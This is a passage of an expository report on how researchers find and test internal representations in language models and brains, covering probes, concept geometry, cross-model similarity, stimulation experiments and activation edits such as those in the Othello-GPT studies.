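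A probe can also fail because it is applied at the wrong position in the text. When a language model writes a long chain of reasoning, a concept may be readable from its activations at some words but not at others. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to find good positions without training a probe at each one. They studied two newer models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, moving an agent through a grid maze. At each position in the reasoning, they used the J-lens to translate the activations into word probabilities, then added up the probabilities of words related to direction. The logarithm of this sum is the concept's "loudness".

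To find which answer the model favored at a given position, the researchers cut off its reasoning there and made it answer. A linear probe trained at random positions predicted this answer 66% of the time at other random positions in GPT-OSS-20B, and 75% of the time at the loudest ones. In Qwen the figures were 35% and 43%, where chance is 25%. The pattern persisted after the researchers excluded direction words such as "left" and the two tokens on either side of them, so the probe was not just relying on words the model had already written.

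Choosing a layer by loudness did not clearly beat the usual practice of probing a middle layer, so loudness is mainly useful for choosing positions. It also could not replace the probe. When the researchers used the direction word that the J-lens ranked highest as the prediction, it was right only 27% of the time at the loudest layer of GPT-OSS-20B. The words indicated that the model was dealing with direction, but a trained probe was needed to tell which direction.

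### What a successful probe shows

A successful probe supports a claim about what information is available in the activations, and that claim has to specify the kind of probe and the data. For Llama-2, the claim would be roughly that a weighted sum of the activations at the end of a well-known place's name predicts the place's coordinates with an R² of about 0.9, if the probe has trained on other places in the same countries. "Llama-2 represents latitude" leaves out those conditions, and the probe's failure on unseen continents shows that they matter. It is even riskier to call a direction "truth" after training a probe on a few hundred sentences about cities.

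Even with good controls, a probe can show only that the activations carry the information, which is the first of Harding's conditions. Finding out whether the model uses that information requires an intervention.

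## How concepts are arranged, within one system and across systems

A probe tests for one concept at a time. Researchers also measure the distances and angles between the vectors for different concepts, for example to find out whether a network separates "king" from "queen" in the same way as "man" from "woman". These measurements also let researchers compare systems that have no units in common, such as a monkey's visual cortex and a person's.

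### From word analogies to concept directions

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that word vectors learned from text could solve analogies by arithmetic. They took the vector for "king", subtracted "man" and added "woman", and the closest word to the result was "queen". This works only if the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". The method does not work for every kind of pair. One set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*). The usual scoring also rules out the three given words as answers, and without this rule the closest word is often "king" itself.

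The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea from words to concepts in general: a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made this precise for the last step of a language model, where it predicts the next word. The model has turned the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x), and it has a fixed output vector γ(y) for every word y. The probability of each word is

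P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

Park and colleagues define a concept by counterfactual pairs, which differ only in that concept. On the output side, the pairs are words. Gender has a linear representation if γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and all similar differences point the same way. On the input side, the pairs are texts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", and the differences between their λ vectors should also point the same way.

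The output-side direction works as a probe. The formula implies that the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)), so projecting λ(x) onto the gender direction shows which gender the model predicts for the next word. The input-side direction is used for steering, since adding it to λ(x) changes the next word's gender but not its language or capitalisation. The two directions can differ because the usual way of measuring angles is partly arbitrary.

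### Why ordinary angles can mislead

Researchers usually compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. But a model's predictions depend only on the products λ(x) · γ(y). If someone skews all the output vectors and changes the input vectors to compensate, the angles change and the predictions don't. Here is an example with four words:

| Word | Output vector | Output vector after skewing |
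|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| queen | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| roi (French for king) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| reine (French for queen) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

In the original version, the step from male to female is (1, 0) and the step from English to French is (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0. After skewing, the language step is (1, 1) and the similarity is 0.71. But if a text's vector is (2, 3) in the original version and (2, 1) in the skewed one, its dot products with the four word vectors are 0, 2, 3 and 5 in both. The two versions therefore make the same predictions and score equally on the training objective.

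Park and colleagues suggest measuring angles in a way that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary freely of each other, as gender and language can. They call this the causal inner product, and the version they use is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. Multiplying by its inverse undoes any stretching or skewing. For the skewed words in the table, the inverse has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). The causal inner product of the gender step (1, 0) and the language step (1, 1) is therefore 4 − 4 = 0, as it was before skewing.

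The same matrix converts output-side directions into input-side ones. It turns (1, 0) into (4, −4), and adding a small multiple of this vector to λ(x) makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing how likely "roi" is relative to "king". Adding (1, 0) instead would favour "roi" as much as "queen". The formula assumes that whether a random word from the vocabulary is French has little to do with its gender, which seems reasonable.

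In tests on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, for 26 of 27 concepts, the word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Adding the input-side gender direction to the vector for "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen".

Most of the 27 directions were also nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. Lee and colleagues explain that this is weaker evidence than it looks, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too. In LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.016. The overlaps, such as those among directions for verb forms, are more informative because random directions would not overlap.

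The dissertation *The Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) derives the geometry from how much changing the vector alters the output probabilities. It uses this geometry to steer one concept with less effect on others.

### Categories and hierarchies

Unlike gender, which has two poles, "animal" has no natural opposite, so Park, Choe and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, represent a category as a vector with a meaningful length as well as a direction. A set of alternatives such as mammal, bird and fish then forms a polytope, a flat-sided shape with a corner for each category (here a triangle). In their account, hierarchies produce right angles. For example, if "animal" is (1, 0, 0), "mammal" could be (1, 1, 0) and "bird" (1, 0, 1). The step from mammal to bird is then (0, −1, 1), which is perpendicular to "animal",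 so it leaves the animal component unchanged. They tested this on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that lists words under broader terms. Lee and colleagues are sceptical of this evidence too, because the rescaling in the causal inner product can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular.

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by testing predictions instead of angles. They also looked at intermediate layers and at names that span several tokens. For a text like "Tokyo is part of", they estimated a linear map from the model's vector for "Tokyo" in an earlier layer to its vector for "Japan" in a later one. Running the map backwards gave a direction for "part of Japan" among the vectors for places. They did this in four models, for hierarchies of places, research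 topics, people, organisations and organisms, and tested the maps on branches they had not used for fitting.

They report two scores. Accuracy is how often the correct parent's direction has the largest dot product with an item's vector. Causality is how often an intervention succeeds: the researchers subtract "part of France" from the vectors for "Paris", add "part of Germany", and check whether the model now considers Germany more likely than France. Each cell gives accuracy, then causality:

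| Model | Places | Topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.69, 0.14 | 0.92, 0.69 | 0.96, 0.75 | 0.90, 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.12 | 0.88, 0.64 | 0.96, 0.52 | 0.75, 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77, 0.55 | 0.62, 0.19 | 0.92, 0.46 | 0.98, 0.52 | 0.81, 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76, 0.55 | 0.58, 0.12 | 0.85, 0.25 | 0.90, 0.46 | 0.80, 0.12 |

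Accuracy ranges from about 0.5 to above 0.9. Causality is mostly between 0.35 and 0.7, except for research topics and Qwen3 14B. Two controls make chance an unlikely explanation. Accuracy fell below 0.02 when the researchers shuffled the parents, and random directions of the same size almost never changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer in the intended way.

In Qwen3 14B, the vectors for organisms indicate the right parent 80% of the time, but moving them along the corresponding directions changes the model's answer only 12% of the time. Sakata and colleagues kept only facts that the model answered correctly, so it evidently has information about the parent. It may use other directions that carry the same information, or later layers may correct the change.

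The directions that influenced answers were also mostly specific to a domain. Maps fitted on one domain often still picked out the right parents in another, but interventions based on them were much less effective. Within a domain, some edits carried over to higher levels. When the researchers changed the country of the Israeli city of Tiberias to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B also favoured Northern Africa over Western Asia and Africa over Asia. Such changes succeeded only 30–45% of the time across the four models.

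### Circles and curves

Days of the week don't fit on a line. If Monday is 1 and Sunday is 7, they are as far apart as possible, although one follows the other. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in a circle, in order, and do the same with months. Day number α sits at roughly

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

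in some plane of the activation space. They call such a feature irreducible, meaning that no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are reducible, because each could have its own direction.

A model can represent the days of the week in a circle without being able to use that circle to add days. GPT-2 solved only 8 of 49 problems like "Two days from Monday is", while Mistral 7B solved 31 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. To test whether the two better models used the circle, the researchers moved a day's vector to another day's position on it and replaced the part of the vector outside the circle's plane with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping the entire vector.

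Engels and colleagues also noticed that "very late on Monday" lies slightly closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" does, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a ring. Time of day moved a weekday's position by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

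The space between days did not represent doubt either. When a text left it unclear whether a flight was on Monday or Tuesday, the vector usually stayed in line with one of the days and moved towards the centre of the ring. Weekdays may be a poor test of continuity because there are only seven, and Gupta and colleagues have not tested a continuous quantity such as colour. But their results give good reason not to assume that every point on a curve drawn through a few measured vectors means something.

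### Which versions of the hypothesis survive

Lee and colleagues distinguish two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version is that networks represent all the features they use as directions, and the weak version is that they represent some features this way. The strong version is false if "direction" means a single line. Besides the weekday circle, the survey lists spirals for numbers and an older type of network that encodes a word's position in concentric shells. The circle is a mild exception, since it lies in a plane and a linear probe can read both of its coordinates. The shells are a more serious exception, because the information is in the length of the vector.

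The weak version is true but uninformative, since no counterexample could refute it. Lee and colleagues recommend limiting each claim to one feature in one layer of one model on one dataset, and stating whether the model uses the feature or only contains it. The choice of feature alone can determine the outcome. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at identifying whether a square held a black or a white piece, but reached 99% when identifying whether the piece belonged to the player about to move.

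Two gaps remain between theory and experiment. Park and colleagues' theorems apply only to the last layer, but linear probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers. It is also unclear why some relations are linear and others aren't. One clue is that linear maps work well for countries and their capitals, which often appear together in training text, but poorly for companies and their chief executives.

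### Comparing systems by their distances

Directions in one network have no counterpart in another, because the two may have different numbers of neurons and no neuron in one corresponds to any in the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gets around this by comparing distances. Suppose we show a dog, a fox and a bridge to an animal while recording two of its neurons, and to an artificial network with three neurons in a layer:

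| Item | Animal (spikes per second) | Network (activations) |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 2) | (2, 4, 0) |
| fox | (5, 2) | (3, 6, 2) |
| bridge | (10, 14) | (0, 0, 4) |

For each system we calculate the distance between every pair of items. The animal's vectors for dog and fox, for example, are √(4² + 0²) = 4 apart. This gives two dissimilarity matrices, with the animal's distance first in each cell and the network's second:

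| | dog | fox | bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0, 0 | 4, 3 | 15, 6 |
| fox | 4, 3 | 0, 0 | 13, 7 |
| bridge | 15, 6 | 13, 7 | 0, 0 |

The matrices are symmetric, so each contains only three distinct distances: 4, 15 and 13 for the animal, and 3, 6 and 7 for the network. The correlation between the two sets is 0.92. In both systems, the dog and the fox are close together and the bridge is far from both.

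We only had to know which vectors belonged to the same item for this calculation, without matching neurons in one system to neurons in the other. Reordering the neurons of either system, or rotating all its vectors together, would not change the result because both preserve all distances.

However, the result depends on the measure. Many researchers correlate the ranks of the distances, so only their order counts. The animal's largest distance is between dog and bridge, while the network's is between fox and bridge, so the rank correlation is only 0.5. Ordinary distances have the same weakness as ordinary angles. In the earlier table, the original distances between king, queen and roi are 1, 1 and 1.41, and the skewed ones are 1, 1.41 and 1. RSA would therefore give a correlation of −0.5 for two models that make identical predictions.

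### Monkeys, people and language models

In 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues used RSA to compare monkeys with people. They used recordings of several hundred neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of two monkeys, a late stage of visual processing, and fMRI of the corresponding area in four people. Both species had seen the same 92 pictures of faces, bodies, animals, plants and objects, which gives 4,186 pairs. The dissimilarities between responses to each pair correlated at about 0.5 across the two species, even though the monkey data measured spikes and the human data measured blood flow. In both species the main division was between living creatures and everything else, with faces forming a tight group of their own. Early visual cortex in people did not show this division, so the pictures' visual similarity alone does not explain it.

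Comparisons between language models and brains more often use encoding models based on a network's vectors. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models this way. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better, and the best explained nearly all the explainable variation in one fMRI dataset. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues found that this result had a serious problem because neighbouring sentences from the same passage had ended up in both the training data and the test data. Brain activity changes slowly, so a predictor based only on which sentences were close together in time did better than the language models.

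Studies that compare distances, such as the hippocampal recordings of people listening to stories, don't require fitting thousands of weights, but researchers must still choose a measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, cite evidence that this choice can change which artificial networks look most like the brain. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes a proposal that would connect comparisons between brains and networks with comparisons among networks. Under this proposal, features that many independently trained networks share should be more likely to match human brain activity than features found in only one.

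### Do AI models converge?

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared 23 language models from six families. It used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the dot products between items rather than the distances and gives 1 for a perfect match. At matching depths, most pairs of models scored above 0.7. These scores were much higher than those between the models and static word vectors, and much higher than when the researchers scrambled the surrounding text, so the models share more than information about which words occur together.

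Hu and colleagues also measured how a word's vector moves when the text includes a question about the word, such as what feelings it evokes. The words had no common shift, and the single best direction explained only 7–15% of the variation in their movements. But words that moved in similar ways in one model generally did so in others too. The researchers could use these similarities in one model to partly predict how words they had left out would move in another.

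A much bolder hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024, is that networks converge on the same representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. They called it the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's view that what we perceive are shadows of an underlying reality. As evidence, they took 1,024 pictures with captions and, for each one, found the ten nearest pictures according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model. They then measured the share of neighbours that the two lists had in common. This share was higher for language models that performed better.

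Other evidence comes from translating vectors between models. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents a method that learns to translate from one text-embedding model to another without examples of the same text embedded by both. The method has to rely on the overall arrangement of the vectors, so it would fail if the two models' arrangements were unrelated. For one pair of models, the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated vector 99% of the time. Without translation, the match was no better than chance.

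*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) extends the comparison to vectors that affect output. It finds that a single rotation, fitted on some words, mostly aligns these vectors between language and vision models. Researchers took a word's vector from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to one region of an image inside a model that handles both images and text. The second model's output then named a different object in that region. This is better evidence than a similarity score because it shows that the transferred vector changes the new model's output.

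### How much agreement there is

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that 1,024 pictures are too few. If only one other picture contains a car, it will be the nearest neighbour of a car in both models. With millions of candidates, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose in the vision model and a caption about the same make in the language model. Expanding the collection to 15 million lowered the score from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still far above chance, but on average the two models shared less than 1% of their ten nearest neighbours. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in collections of a million or more, so the larger number of candidates does not by itself explain the drop.

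The trend has also weakened. Recent language models that do better on tests of reasoning and knowledge don't match vision models as well as the original trend would predict. Longer captions improved the match only up to about 100–250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't explain the whole gap.

Gröger and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that some measures give higher scores to larger networks even if the networks have nothing in common. CKA rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which picture 200 times and repeated the whole analysis for each shuffle. If the real score is s and 95% of the scores fall at or below τ, the calibrated score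 is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A score of 0.6 with τ at 0.5 becomes 0.2. The correlation between CKA and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis instead, on which models come to agree about which things are close to each other but not about the overall layout.

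Koepke and colleagues think even this is too generous, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is a coarse test. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) finds that after calibration models do agree on large-scale relations as well as local ones, but much less on exact distances. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that 44 vision and language models share the directions between items even where the items' positions differ.

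These results are easier to reconcile than their names suggest. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank the measures by strictness. They note that the Platonic hypothesis requires agreement on the strictest measure, but the evidence for it comes from one of the most lenient. For example, vision and language models agree that dogs are more like foxes than like bridges, but they agree much less on which dogs are most alike.

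### A shared world or shared data?

Models might agree because they learned about the same world or because they learned from much the same data. Nearly all large language models train on overlapping text from the internet, so agreement among them is weak evidence for the Platonic hypothesis. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three of four models grouped concepts from the same topic, but only one grouped true synonyms that look different. This result is easier to explain by which words appear together than by what they mean. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) shows how similarity could arise from the structure of the text. In its model of language, different languages share high-level rules for building sentences and differ in low-level ones, which could lead a network trained on them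 to represent a sentence and its translation similarly.

Comparing language models with a vision model trained without any text is a better test. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compared the distances between 100 concrete concepts in two language models with those in such a vision model, and found a correlation of 0.385. 84% of this association remained after controlling for how often the words occur together, so word statistics alone don't seem to explain the agreement. But it could still come from people's choices about what to photograph and write about, since dogs appear on sofas in both pictures and stories. The comparison between monkeys and people avoids this problem because neither learned from the internet, but the two species inherited similar visual systems, which could also explain why they agree.

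*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects the dispute with the disjunction problem. A matching state in another network doesn't determine whether either state represents only dogs or dogs-or-dim-foxes, since both networks could make the same mistake. To separate the explanations, researchers could train networks on data with unusual associations, such as dogs mostly in boats, and see whether their representations still agree with those of networks trained on ordinary data.

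## Interventions: changing an inner state to see whether it matters

Probes, brain decoders and similarity scores can find information in a system, but they don't show whether the system uses it. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of experiments that stimulate the visual cortex, describe a case where the brain apparently doesn't. Each eye sees a slightly different image, and the brain uses the differences to judge depth. If an experimenter reverses light and dark in one eye's image, neurons in the visual cortex still respond consistently to the differences, and a decoder could read depth from them, but the viewer sees no coherent depth.

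Researchers can change an inner state to test whether it is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. It is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if producing the state produces the behaviour. Suppose a fire alarm has two smoke detectors and one battery. Triggering either detector sounds the alarm, so each is sufficient, but neither is necessary, because the alarm still works if one detector is removed. The battery is necessary, although it carries no information about fire. Sufficiency also depends on the rest of the system, since a detector can't sound the alarm without the battery.

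### Biasing a monkey's judgement

Some of the best evidence from brains comes from area MT, where neighbouring neurons respond most strongly to the same direction of motion. In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) trained rhesus monkeys to watch a patch of flickering dots. On each trial, some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions while the rest appeared at random places. The monkey reported the direction by looking at one of two lights, and got a drink if it was correct.

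The researchers first used a toxin to damage a small part of MT on one side of a monkey's brain. The next day, the monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction in the affected half of its view. It did as well as before in the other half, and it could still judge the orientation of stationary stripes. It recovered within a week. Another monkey, which lost all of MT on one side, improved but never recovered completely. MT is therefore necessary for normal performance, but other areas can partly compensate for its loss.

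The team then passed a weak current of 10 microamps through an electrode in MT on half of the trials, chosen at random. If the neurons near the electrode preferred upward motion and the monkey relied on them, stimulation should have made it answer "up" more often. Stimulation significantly changed the answers at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys, and at 29 of the 30 it shifted them towards the neurons' preferred direction. The shift was equivalent to making an extra 7.7% of the dots move that way in one session, and an extra 20.1% in another. If a monkey is right 82% of the time when 10% of the dots move together, and its answers follow a standard S-shaped curve, a 7.7-point shift would raise its "up" answers to completely random dots from 50% to about 76%.

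A current of this size directly activates neurons within about 0.085 mm of the electrode, but those neurons can then excite others. Two observations suggest that the effect stayed fairly local. Stimulation at two sites only 0.25 mm apart, where the neurons preferred opposite directions, biased the monkey in opposite directions. Stimulation also had little or no effect when the dots appeared in a part of the view that the neurons did not respond to. Stronger currents are less specific. *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex* reports that stimulation can both bias monkeys and make them worse at telling directions apart, and that the second effect becomes dominant at around 80 microamps.

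Few concepts are laid out as conveniently for electrical stimulation as motion is in MT. In one patient's hippocampus, the same wire picked up a cell that responded to Vladimir Putin and another that responded to the Taj Mahal. Stimulating through that wire could hardly have activated one cell without the other.

### Distorting faces

In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues at Stanford stimulated face-selective areas in a 45-year-old man who had electrodes on the surface of his brain for epilepsy treatment. Two neighbouring electrodes lay over parts of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, where both fMRI and the electrodes had recorded the strongest responses to faces. When a current of 2 to 4 milliamps passed between them, the man told the examiner, "You just turned into somebody else. Your face metamorphosed." He reported such distortions in all seven trials of this stimulation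 while looking at real faces, but in none of four sham trials and none of three trials that stimulated nearby tissue that was not face-selective. A television and a balloon appeared to change only slightly, in ways he could not describe well.

The trials were few, and the patient knew that the doctors wanted to hear about changes. Still, suggestion alone can't easily explain the difference between faces and other objects, because the sham trials produced no changes. The result shows that disturbing this tissue disturbs the perception of faces. It is weaker evidence that activity in this tissue is enough to make someone see a face, since the man was always looking at a real face when he saw one change.

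Each electrode covered roughly 500,000 neurons, and the current could also travel along their fibres to other areas. In another patient, described in *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation*, stimulating one face-selective region weakened face-selective activity in distant regions on both sides of the brain. The tissue under Parvizi's electrodes might therefore represent faces itself, or stimulating it might disrupt a larger network that does.

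The effect also varies between sites and patients. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* reports that stimulating some face-selective sites distorted faces while stimulating others did not, and a study of ten patients found distortions only when the right side of the brain was stimulated. Cicmil and Krug describe one experiment in which stimulation caused face-related hallucinations or trouble naming familiar faces at two-thirds of face-selective sites, and another in which stimulating the area produced only a spot of light or nothing. A site's strong response to faces is evidently a poor guide to what stimulating it will do.

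### Reactivating a memory

In mice, researchers can choose neurons by their earlier activity instead of their location. In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) used a gene that neurons switch on when they have recently been active. They linked it to the production of a protein that makes a neuron fire under blue light. A drug in the animals' food blocked production of the protein. The researchers withdrew the drug, gave the mice electric shocks in one box, and then restored the drug so that no more neurons would be labelled. This left the protein in a small population of cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, that had been active during the shocks.

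The researchers then put the mice in a different box, where nothing bad had happened, and shone light into the dentate gyrus through an optical fibre. The mice froze, a sign of fear, about 15% of the time. When they shortened the labelling period from two days to one, so that it marked fewer unrelated cells, freezing rose to about 25%. Labelling and lighting both sides of the brain raised it to about 35%. Mice that return to a box where they received shocks typically freeze about 60% of the time.

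The controls make this more convincing than most stimulation experiments. Light had no such effect on mice that had been through the same training without shocks, or on mice whose labelled cells had a fluorescent protein but no light-sensitive one. In another control, the researchers labelled the cells active in a harmless box and then gave the shocks in a different one. These mice had a fear memory and light-sensitive cells, but the cells had been labelled in the harmless box, and light did not make the mice freeze.

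Stimulation spread here too, activating about as many cells in CA3, the next part of the hippocampus, as a return to the frightening box did. This spread is less of a problem than the spread of current under a surface electrode, because activity also has to pass from one region to the next during natural recall.

Liu and colleagues point out that their experiment showed that activating the labelled cells is sufficient for recall, not that the cells are necessary for it. The hippocampus has parallel routes, so a mouse might recall the box without them. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a review, lists a later experiment in which silencing labelled cells during recall weakened the fear response. It also covers a false-memory experiment in which researchers reactivated cells that had been active in a harmless box while shocking the mice elsewhere. The mice later froze in the harmless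 box as if they had been shocked there, which is rare evidence about error in a brain.

A failed attempt to reactivate a memory is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* reports that the cells for one memory are spread over many brain regions, and that recall depends on how fast the light used to reactivate them flashes. Twenty flashes a second works in the dentate gyrus, but four a second works better in two other regions. Someone who tried only the faster rate might have concluded that those two regions played no part in the memory.

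### Lesions in a machine that people understand

It is hard to tell how often lesion studies lead to the right answer, because nobody knows in advance what a piece of brain does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a device that engineers understand completely. In a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from 1970s home computers with 3,510 transistors, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* still started.

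Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some of these stopped only *Donkey Kong*. They are parts of simple circuits that do things like adding two numbers, and *Donkey Kong* happened to need a circuit that the other games did not. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might have mistaken them for transistors specific to *Donkey Kong*.

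The lesions correctly showed which parts were necessary, but it would be a mistake to label a part with the behaviour that fails without it. A fire alarm fails without its battery, for example, but the battery doesn't represent fire. Jonas and Kording suggest that the results would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single mathematical operation. Researchers need a hypothesis about what a part computes, and a task in which different hypotheses predict different failures. The monkey experiments had both, because the neurons' preferred direction predicted which way the answers would shift.

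### Editing activations

In an artificial network, researchers can change an activation vector exactly and leave everything else in that layer alone. Most edits are variations on three operations. Take the vector h = (2, 1, 0) and the direction d = (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the beginning of the report, where h · d = 2 was the score for "dog":

| Edit | Formula | Edited vector | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
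| Ablation | h′ = h − (h · d)d | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 |
| Patching | h′ = h + [(h* − h) · d]d | (2.6, 1.8, 0) | 3 |
| Steering | h′ = h + αd | (3.8, 3.4, 0) | 5 |

Ablation removes the vector's component along d and tests necessity. Patching replaces that component with the one from h*, the network's vector for another input (here (1, 3, 5), which scores 3). Researchers can also patch the whole vector by setting h′ = h*. Steering adds a chosen amount α of the direction d (here α = 3). Patching and steering mostly test sufficiency. After each edit, the rest of the network runs normally, and researchers compare its output with the output it gives without the edit.

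### Othello-GPT

In the best-known use of such edits, researchers tested whether a network trained only on lists of Othello moves represents the board. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Suppose three neighbouring squares in a row are empty, white and black, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the middle disc were black, the move would trap nothing in that line.

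Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "D3, C5", and the model's only task was to predict the next one. The data did not include the board, the rules or the colours of the pieces. After training, the model's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memory cannot explain this, because another copy trained without any of the games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games, still made illegal choices only 0.02% of the time.

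The researchers then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, which was only somewhat better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong on 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the untrained network, so training had put information about the board into the activations.

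To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues changed the colour of one disc in the activations while leaving the list of moves alone. They adjusted the activation vector x in small steps:

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

L is the probe's loss when the correct answer is the altered board B′, and α is the size of the step. The method works like training a probe, except that it changes the activations and keeps the probe fixed. The researchers repeated the edit at five successive layers because one edit was not enough. Later layers also draw on activations at earlier moves, which still reflected the original board.

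If the model uses the board to choose moves, its predictions should now be legal on B′. Suppose B′ allows the moves A, B and E, and the model's top three are A, B and C. C counts as a wrong inclusion and E as an omission, for an error of 2. Over 1,000 test positions, the average error was 0.12, or about one wrong move in every 17 positions. The model's predictions before the edit had an average error of 2.68 when scored against the altered boards.

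This comes close to meeting all three conditions for representation. The activations carry information about the board, and the model's choices depend on it. After an edit, the activations misrepresent the game actually played, and the model makes moves that would be legal on the edited board. The researchers also mapped which squares mattered for a particular move by flipping each in turn and measuring how much the move's probability fell. In the model trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares whose discs made the move legal. In a version trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it had learned some strategy.

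Li and colleagues concluded that the code for the board was nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. The model predicts moves for both players, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. The model encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A probe for colour has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do for the same reason that it cannot detect agreement between subject and verb.

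With the new labels, linear probes were almost perfect, and Nanda and colleagues could change the predicted moves by simple vector arithmetic. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) independently found the same code and changed the predicted moves by editing only one layer. The edits were imperfect, since newly legal moves tended to receive lower probabilities than moves that had been legal all along. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), later studies support a two-step account in which the model first updates its representation of the board and then computes the legal moves from it.

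Othello is an unusually favourable case. The board has only 64 squares, and the researchers knew the state of each one and exactly what the model should do if one changed. Hardly any concept in ordinary language allows such a precise prediction.

### Removing what a probe finds

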